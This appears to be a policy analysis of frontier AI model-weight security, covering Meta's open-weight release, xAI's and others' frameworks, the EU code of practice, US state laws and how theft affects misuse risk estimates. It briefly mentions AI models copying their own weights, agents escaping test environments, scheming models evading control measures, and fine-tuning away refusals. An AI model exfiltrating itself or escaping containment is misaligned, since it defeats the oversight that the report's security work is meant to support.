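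| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | October | Open | Extra safety training; meets the thresholds for release |

Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) gave credit to "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards". In August, Meta released the much smaller Muse Glimmer for download, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open.

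The safeguards that Meta cited in April can't justify the October release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without Meta's filters or monitoring. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta did extra safety training for this reason and found "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Those results describe the model before users modify it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces accompanying support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which researchers have used to undo safety training.

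The most important result is how dangerous the model becomes after someone retrains it. Meta says in its announcement that the model met the thresholds for release, but not whether it met them before safeguards were applied or only with them. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and to a full evaluation report "available soon". Meta therefore published the weights, which it can't recall, before the full report. It also cites a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April rules may already have changed.

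Hardware requirements are less of a barrier to misusing Muse Spark Open than to misusing the largest open models. Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta's April framework lets evaluators consider whether misuse actors could get enough computing power, but it is hard to argue that they couldn't get enough for this model.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open models carry distinct risks but urged policymakers not to ban them. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Claude's safeguards blocked some of Hugging Face's analysis of the break-in by OpenAI's agents,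 so the company used open models instead.

The letter is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't rebut Cappos, because open models can be useful to defenders even if their safeguards are worth very little. Meta itself seems to accept that openness has limits. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. In practice, Meta publishes models somewhat behind its best, which reduces H at release but gives no assurance about what people will later build on them.

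### xAI: a long list of thieves and little evidence

The current framework of xAI (now SpaceXAI) took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) promises to maintain a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences should stop, and to review it at least once a year. These attackers include "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors".

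Taken at face value, xAI's wording covers more attackers than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes both states that target the company and insiders with access to the most sensitive systems. But xAI doesn't distinguish a state's routine hacking from its highest-priority operations, or a temporary contractor from a senior engineer. RAND puts these attackers in different classes, and in 2024 it thought no company could stop the strongest. The Security Goal may be more precise, but xAI doesn't commit to publishing it.

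As evidence, xAI cites NIST 800-171 and SOC 2 Type II, two general standards. It bases its security on the first, which sets US government requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. It also has SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Both are useful, and the audit provides independent evidence, but neither was designed to test whether a state could steal a model. xAI does not cite NIST 800-172, a supplement to 800-171 for defending such information against advanced attackers.

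xAI's specific measures are encrypting the weights, restricting access by employee role, and monitoring in real time for unauthorised transfers. It also tries to prevent large-scale distillation of its models' reasoning, which it says can reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. xAI gives no test results for these measures in its framework, and does not assign stronger security to more dangerous models.

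How much credit xAI can give its safeguards against misuse for hacking depends partly on how well it protects its model weights. xAI says leading models can already help meaningfully with cyberattacks, and that well-resourced groups could use them to speed up their operations. It relies on refusal training, filters and monitoring to prevent this. Those safeguards can stop a state only if the state can't steal the weights, and xAI's general certificates give little reason to think it couldn't.

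## What the European code of practice and US state laws require

The "Security Goal" in xAI's framework has the same name as a requirement in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers to protect the most advanced models from cyberattack. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that partly address weight security, but these laws mostly require developers to describe their own practices.

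### Article 55 and the code

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. This requirement does not specify what level is adequate or which attackers the developer has to stop.

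The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, is more specific. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, one of them on security. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

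### The attackers a Security Goal must cover

A signatory has to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later.

The code describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company. This description is almost identical to RAND's OC3 outsider, except that the budget is in euros. The minimum security required against outside attackers is therefore close to SL3, although the code doesn't use RAND's levels.

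The European code of practice defines insiders broadly, including senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, and AI models that copy their own weights. The definition also covers accidental leaks. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with access to the systems that process weights, so Anthropic seems to need a broader Security Goal for the EU than the one in its own policy.

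The European code covers nation states only by implication, among the "other expected threat actors". The developer of a model with strong hacking abilities could hardly claim that it doesn't expect states to be interested, but the code lets the developer decide which state operations its defences should stop.

### The listed measures

| Purpose | Measures in the code |
|---|---|
| Keep track of copies | An internal register of every device and place that stores weights; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
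| Protect stored copies | Strong encryption, with the keys in dedicated hardware; restricted entry to data centres |
| Protect copies in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate"; limits on output rates; few people with direct access |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, training, and isolated environments for models |
| Test the defences | Attacks by testers, rewards for people who report flaws, integrity tests of staff, and a team that responds to alerts |

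These measures don't match any one of RAND's levels. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, but the words "as appropriate" give the developer a lot of discretion. The code does not list approval by a second person, which is part of both SL3 and ASL-3. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable.

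The requirement for outside checks is also flexible. The code lists regular security reviews by independent experts "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a large security team could argue that it doesn't need the reviews.

The code requires signatories to protect "unreleased" weights, which include those of models they already sell access to through an app. These weights can still be stolen, and a signatory has to keep protecting them until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them.

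### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Each new open-weight release can therefore exempt some closed models, and Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 may have done so.

The code doesn't explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. A closed model might be worse than an open one at coding and mathematics but better at biology, because the open model's developer filtered out biological data. The closed model would score lower on a general benchmark, but a thief who wanted a biological weapon would prefer it. Signatories are supposed to interpret the code's terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the closed model should probably not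 qualify as inferior, although the wording would let a developer argue that it does.

### Security as a condition for proceeding

Under the code, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The security commitment applies the same test to the risks from theft and unauthorised access or release. When the signatory judges the total risk, it must leave a safety margin in case its safeguards or security fail.

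The developer must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer compares the risk when safeguards and security are in place to the risk from the model at its full capability, which is very close to stating the safeguard credit. The developer must also explain how the security measures meet the Security Goal and how far they follow outside guidance. Samwald and colleagues give RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance.

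Under the code, a developer should include theft in its risk estimate. With the starting values from the first section, a developer that considered only its product would report a risk of 0.02 instead of 0.069.

However, the developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. It can also express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely", so it could call the risk of theft acceptable without giving a value for s. The AI Office receives the full reasoning and can challenge it, but the public gets at most a summary.

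The code also requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and lists fine-tuning as one of the attacks to consider. Researchers have easily removed refusals from open models, so a developer that publishes its weights could rarely meet this requirement with refusal training alone.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require developers to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Inadequate safeguards can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

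The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* separates them into two groups. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, with a focus on physical, human and AI-related threats to the models.

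Those threats could include a break-in at a data centre, a dishonest employee and a model that copies itself, but the published accounts don't quote the questions. The immediate cause of the questions was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, so the Commission may have been more interested in containing models than in preventing theft.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients of the requests. She warned that terrorists could one day obtain powerful models. On 11 October, the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and that a request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, also have longer to comply.

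The Commission is building secure environments in which to test leading models itself. Tests there could show what a model can do and how well its refusals work, but little about whether someone could steal it from the developer. To check that, people who understand the developer's own systems need to inspect them. When the code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit more technical experts, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

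### Three state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the company "secures unreleased model weights". Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing.

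New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, contains a similar duty. A developer's framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois passed SB 315 the same year. The framework that law requires must address cybersecurity, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely tracks the other two.

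| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Sets a security level | No, requires a description | No, requires a description | No, requires a description |
| Independent audit required | No | No | Yes, every year for large developers |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

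As in the European code, "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, so it would include a model that people can use but not download. A developer might argue that the duty ends once the model is on sale, but that would make little sense, because safeguards on models already on sale depend most on keeping the weights private.

None of the three laws requires a developer to name the attackers it aims to stop. A short list of measures, like the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, would probably be enough to comply. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are hard to break.

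The audits in Illinois reduce this problem only slightly. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois auditors will check this, but they compare a company's conduct with its own rules, so a company whose rules allow weak security can pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company of this size.

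### A hypothetical theft

Suppose that in March 2028 a criminal group copies the weights of a closed model sold in Europe and all three states. The developer has signed the European code and earns well over $500 million a year. Its security staff discover the theft on a Monday, and nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

| | Must the developer report the theft now? | If someone later uses the copy to kill a person |
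|---|---|---|
| European code | Yes, within five days | Within ten days |
| California | No | Within 15 days |
| New York | Probably not | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Probably not | Within 72 hours |

Under the European code, the deadline is Saturday. The code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the reporting period begins once the developer has a reasonable suspicion of one. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It's unclear when such an incident is resolved, since the developer can repair its defences but can't get the copy back. The reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so the public might not learn of the theft.

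The theft would also undermine the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer would have to reassess those risks, update its report and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

California's definition of a critical safety incident, as given in a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, includes the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer would therefore have no duty to report the theft to the state's Office of Emergency Services on that Monday. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a shorter deadline of 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this applies to critical safety incidents, and a theft that hasn't hurt anyone doesn't seem to be one.

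Waiting for an injury defeats much of the purpose of reporting a theft. An early report could help the authorities look for the thieves, warn likely targets, or watch for websites that offer the model. After an attack, the developer may not know that the attacker used its model, because it has no records from the stolen copy. It might therefore never have to report the theft.

New York's law originally came closer to solving this problem. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes how it listed unauthorised access to the weights as a possible safety incident. An event could qualify if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so the theft in this example would have had a good chance of qualifying. The 2026 amendments brought the law closer to California's, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in California,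 New York and Illinois as nearly identical. The condition that someone must be hurt therefore probably applies in New York and Illinois too.

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A slow investigation could therefore delay the report by weeks. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* gives the same 72-hour limit for Illinois.

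The states could still act against the developer if the theft revealed that it hadn't followed its own framework, for example by leaving copies of the weights unencrypted after promising to encrypt them. The Illinois auditors might discover such a failure at their next annual review. If the developer had done everything it promised, the theft alone would not mean it had broken its duty to follow the framework.

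### Credit for safeguards without matching security

None of these laws expressly forbids a developer from crediting its safeguards without weight security to match. In the three states, a developer could publish a framework that relies on classifiers and refusal training, describe modest protection for the weights, and release a dangerous model. The state could object if the developer misled the public or broke its own rules, but not just because the security was too weak to support its claims about the safeguards.

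The European code comes much closer to a prohibition. A signatory that couldn't justify the risk of theft would have to improve its security or hold back the model, however good its classifiers were. The rule's strength depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a developer's judgement of what risk is acceptable. By mid-October 2026, the Office had asked questions about security but had not publicly rejected any developer's answer.

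## Whether the security levels match the adversaries

A developer that signs the European code must specify which kinds of thieves its security is meant to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ greatly on this in their own policies.

| Company | Misuse actor | Thieves it aims to stop | Thieves it excludes | Evidence it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic science training; for novel weapons, well-resourced teams | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to systems that process weights | States that target the company, about ten elite non-state groups, insiders with access to those systems | List of controls, general certificates, penetration tests, unpublished outside audits |
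| OpenAI | Novices in biology; skilled hackers in cybersecurity | "External and internal adversaries" | None named | Short lists of measures, alignment with general standards |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | For weapons and hacking, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; more for AI research | States, by implication, for weapons and hacking | Penetration tests, without published results |
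| Meta | Anyone who could use a model to cause a catastrophe | "Internal and external threat actors" | None named | Overview in the report on each model |
| xAI | For hacking, well-resourced groups | Sophisticated non-state groups, insiders, state-sponsored attackers | None named | Outside audit of general controls |

Anthropic has the longest list of exclusions, but it is also the only one of the five that publishes such a list.

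Most of the evidence is about security in general. Anthropic holds SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates, and OpenAI and xAI cite similar standards. Anthropic also hires penetration testers to simulate attacks, which tests its defences more directly. But no company in the table appears to have published results showing how well its defences hold up against a particular class of attacker.

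### The argument for matching security to the misuse actor

Anthropic's reasons for excluding states and Google's reasons for choosing SL2+ form a single argument. Novices who want a weapon can't steal the weights from a leading developer, and any state capable of the theft doesn't need the model's help to build a weapon. If both claims are true, nobody can both steal the weights and gain much from misusing them. The developer can then concentrate on classifiers and skip defences against states, since those defences would slow its research and might not work.

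The claim about novices is strong. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. RAND's OC3 attackers have up to $1 million and ten experienced professionals. A developer at SL3 should therefore stop attackers with more than thirty times a novice's budget, and the novice's budget must also cover the weapon. The claim is much weaker for hacking, because the people best able to misuse a model like Astra may also be good at stealing its weights.

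Whether the claim about states holds depends on what the model can do. It holds best for a model that mainly helps undergraduates, although a state with excellent hackers but no biological weapons programme could use even that model to start one. It is weaker for models that can do the work of rare experts, and it fails for models that automate AI research.

Even if both claims are true, the weights may not be safe from misuse, because the thief can pass them on to someone else.

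### Onward transfer

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. The chance s that a misuse actor gets the weights is therefore roughly:

s ≈ d + e × q

Here d is the chance that the misuse actor steals the weights directly, e is the chance that an attacker excluded from the security standard steals them, and q is the chance that the excluded attacker's copy then reaches the misuse actor. Suppose d is 1 per cent, e 20 per cent and q 10 per cent. Then s is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 per cent, and two thirds of that comes from attackers the developer chose to exclude from the standard.

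A developer that considered only direct theft would put s at 1 per cent. With j, the chance that the safeguards fail, at 0.02 and the harm H at 1, it would estimate the total risk at about 0.030. Including onward transfer raises the estimate to about 0.049.

The result depends heavily on e and q, which nobody has measured. The table shows s for different values of e and q, with d fixed at 1 per cent.

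| Chance of theft by an excluded attacker | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 6% | 26% |

If q is 1 per cent, the developer can nearly ignore the excluded attackers. If e is 20 per cent, these attackers become the larger part of the problem once q is above 5 per cent. In the original example, either preventing all direct theft by novices or halving the chance of state theft would lower s from 3 to 2 per cent.

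Excluded thieves also differ in what they would do with a copy. An angry employee seems more likely than an intelligence agency to post the weights online. If an insider had a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights and a 50 per cent chance of then making them public, this would add half a percentage point to s. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of q for each kind of thief it excludes.

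The recipient still has to run the model and get past its refusals, which may be weaker than they seem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a model OpenAI released on 17 November. An early version rarely refused requests about evading screening, presumably the checks suppliers run on DNA orders, when the separate biological classifiers were switched off. Versions with the full safeguards always refused.

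After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers. But the fully protected product had not shown how little a stolen copy of the earlier version would refuse. SecureBio also received a version without any biological safeguards. A thief who stole that version could distribute it without altering it.

### Whether a state would keep the weights

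*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful. But a government has its own reasons to be careful with a stolen model.

The main reason for a government not to publish a model it has stolen is that the model gives an advantage only while rivals don't have it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". A government that agreed would be unlikely to publish a model it had worked hard to steal. Publishing the weights would also alert the developer, which could then look for the intruders and shut them out. A terrorist group might also use the published model against the thief's own country, or start a pandemic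 that spread there.

These are good reasons to expect that a state wouldn't publish the weights on purpose, but they apply less to accidents. To benefit from the model, the state has to let people use it. Its intelligence service might give copies to the army, research institutes and favoured companies, each with its own staff and security. If 15 organisations held copies and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing one, the chance of at least one loss over three years would be about 36 per cent. Some of those losses would come too late to matter, because the model would be out of date.

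States have lost control of dangerous secrets before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely traced to the US National Security Agency. About a month after the most damaging release, the WannaCry attack, which Western governments blamed on North Korea, used one of those tools to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

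In the 1970s, the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan stole designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Neither case gives a value for q. Khan sold to governments rather than novices, and journalists and historians remember the secrets that escaped better than the many that didn't. Model weights are easier to copy than centrifuges, but they lose value faster.

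A state might also share the weights deliberately, for example with an ally or an armed group it supports. Its reasons for not publishing the model would apply less strongly here, because it could share the weights privately and choose recipients it trusted. Those recipients might guard the weights less carefully than the state does.

A stolen model's abilities could spread even if its weights stayed secret. A government holding the weights could let its country's AI companies train their own models on the stolen model's answers. If those companies then published their models, as 80,000 Hours says most Chinese AI companies do with their best ones, the public could get much of the stolen model's ability.

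People also disagree about how likely a state is to obtain the weights. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, who has worked as a researcher at both companies, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies work there. He also says AI companies do little to vet staff, although OpenAI says it screens employees. NDTV reports no independent evidence for the claim about spies. If Coxon is right, e is higher, especially for companies that exclude insiders with access to the weights. However, q would not rise, because a disciplined spy would deliver the weights only to his own government.

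A private transfer or an accidental loss seems more likely than a state posting the weights online. For a state, a q of either 1 or 10 per cent is plausible.

### Whether open models make theft irrelevant

Another reply to worries about theft is that keeping weights secret delays misuse only briefly. If anyone will soon be able to download an equally capable model, a misuse actor can wait instead of stealing one. Several organisations have measured how long the wait would be.

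Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in hacking. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same open model as AISI, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking, from October.

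| Who measured | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

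AISI measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure is a reason to be cautious about that trend, although it comes from different tests.

A lag of four months can still be a large difference in ability. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is also based on how long open models took to match past closed models, and they may take more or less time to match today's. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

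CAISI's tests show how large those jumps were. In ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in the engine that runs website code in Chrome and tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each. GLM-5.2 completed 21 per cent of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. CAISI tested the closed models with their separate safeguards switched off, much as a thief would run them. In July 2026, someone choosing between GLM-5.2 and a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have had a strong reason to prefer the stolen copy.

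Distillation may also explain part of the open models' progress. If so, better defences against it would lengthen the lag, and stolen weights would remain valuable for longer.

### When a lead of a few months matters

Hackers can benefit from a short lead because they can use a stolen model immediately. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. If defenders need five months and the lag is six, they finish in time if nobody steals the model. But an attacker who steals it two months after release has three months to use it before the defenders finish.

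Biological weapons take longer to develop. Clymer and colleagues count only projects of more than two weeks as serious attempts, and think a novice might need months. If an equally capable open model appeared six months after a model's release, a novice who received stolen weights two months after the release could start four months earlier than one who waited for the open model. A year-long project would then finish at most four months sooner. That could still matter if other defences, such as screening of DNA orders, were improving.

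Stealing a model before release lengthens the thief's lead. If a thief takes a model three months before release and the public gets the same abilities six months after release, the lead is nine months. A spy who stays inside the company can steal each new model, so the lead could continue indefinitely. For a state using the models to speed up its own AI research, this continuing access could be worth far more than one stolen model.

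The argument about waiting also applies to the developer's other safeguards. Let b be the chance that a misuse actor can get the same help from an open model. If this is independent of the closed model's safeguards and security, the safeguard credit becomes:

credit = (1 − b) × (1 − s) × (1 − j) × H

With s at 0.03, j at 0.02 and H at 1, raising b from 0 to 0.5 lowers the credit from about 0.95 to about 0.48 and halves the risk that theft adds. A developer that dismisses theft on the grounds that open models will soon be as good therefore can't also claim full credit for its classifiers.

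Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets requirements for arguments of this kind. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because other models pose much of that risk anyway, the policy requires it to analyse its competitors' abilities and safeguards. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company can still use the argument, but these requirements make it harder to use casually.

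### Whether open models have the same dangerous abilities

How far a model lags overall is a poor guide to how far it lags in any one dangerous capability. According to CBS News, Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is Moonshot's own claim, but such uneven results are common.

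Open models can already do serious damage through hacking. In a report dated 29 October, Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 to make and needed only one click from the victim. The model's refusals would probably offer little protection. CAISI found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, never refused to develop attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, even before anyone tried to remove its refusals.

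Longer attacks are harder for open models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so this result doesn't show how either model would do against a well-defended company.

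The evidence on biology is thinner. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found the biological abilities of several open models "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with this. They found no clear jump in biological ability over earlier models, and so no clear sign that open developers now have more catching up to do.

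Other tests are less helpful here. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them than American models did. But CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. AISI says its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

Guerra also says that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, and that it is very hard to test how much a model would help with the whole process. Two models could therefore score the same on written questions but differ in the practical help that a struggling novice needs most.

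The claim that open models make theft irrelevant is therefore strongest for biological help to novices, if RAND's result applies to the newest closed models, and weakest for advanced hacking and automated AI research. It is also stronger for a model that has been on sale for a year than for one still in testing.

### Theft in published safety cases

A safety case for misuse safeguards has to assume or show that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed public example, for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer pays testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. It then estimates how many novices would give up because of the extra time. In simplified form:

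p_after(t + E) = p_before(t)

Here p_before(t) is a novice's chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, and E is the time needed to evade the safeguards. Suppose a project takes 60 days with the unprotected model and E is 90 days. With the safeguards, the novice needs 150 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. With a stolen copy, E falls to almost nothing once someone has removed the refusals.

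Including the risk of theft could change whether a developer meets its risk limit. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, of which an average of 0.1 would succeed without AI, 0.2 with the protected model and 2 with the unprotected one. The protected model adds 0.1 successful attacks a year. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that the weights have leaked to all the novices, the average becomes 0.97 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.254, so the model adds 0.154. A developer whose limit was 0.12 added attacks a year would pass if it ignored theft and fail if it included it.

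Clymer and colleagues support their claims about the testers with many pieces of evidence, including how the developer pays them and what they know about the safeguards. For the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, they cite the developer's own procedures and state in one line that no outsider seems "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". They don't break this down by type of thief. The omission is understandable in an illustrative case about safeguards on a company's own service, but a real developer that copied the structure would be assuming that nobody will steal the weights.

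The emergency plan doesn't work for theft either. The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month by repairing the safeguards or restricting access. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a month is fast enough. A public leak of the weights would have the same effect on novices as the jailbreak, but the developer could not repair the leaked copies or restrict access to them.

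*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities from the argument that specific protections control those abilities. It includes securing the weights against theft as one component of the second argument.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) deals with models that secretly pursue their own goals, but it faces the same problem, because the measures that control such a model work only while they are in use. The paper assumes they stay in use and names theft as a major way this assumption could fail. It also says security must match the interest of potential attackers, including insiders and nation states. This is stricter than matching security to the misuse actor, because a state may want a model for reasons unrelated to the misuse the safeguards should prevent.

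Of the companies' documents, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report comes closest to arguing the point, because it assesses both direct theft and a public leak. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra does not include theft among the pathways to severe harm.

A developer could improve on the example by Clymer and colleagues by replacing the single line about outsiders with three claims. The first is that the misuse actor is unlikely to steal the weights directly. The second is that each excluded attacker is unlikely either to steal them or to pass them on. The third is that if the weights leak, the developer will find out in time to limit the harm. The third claim would be the hardest to support, because the developer can't recall a private copy.
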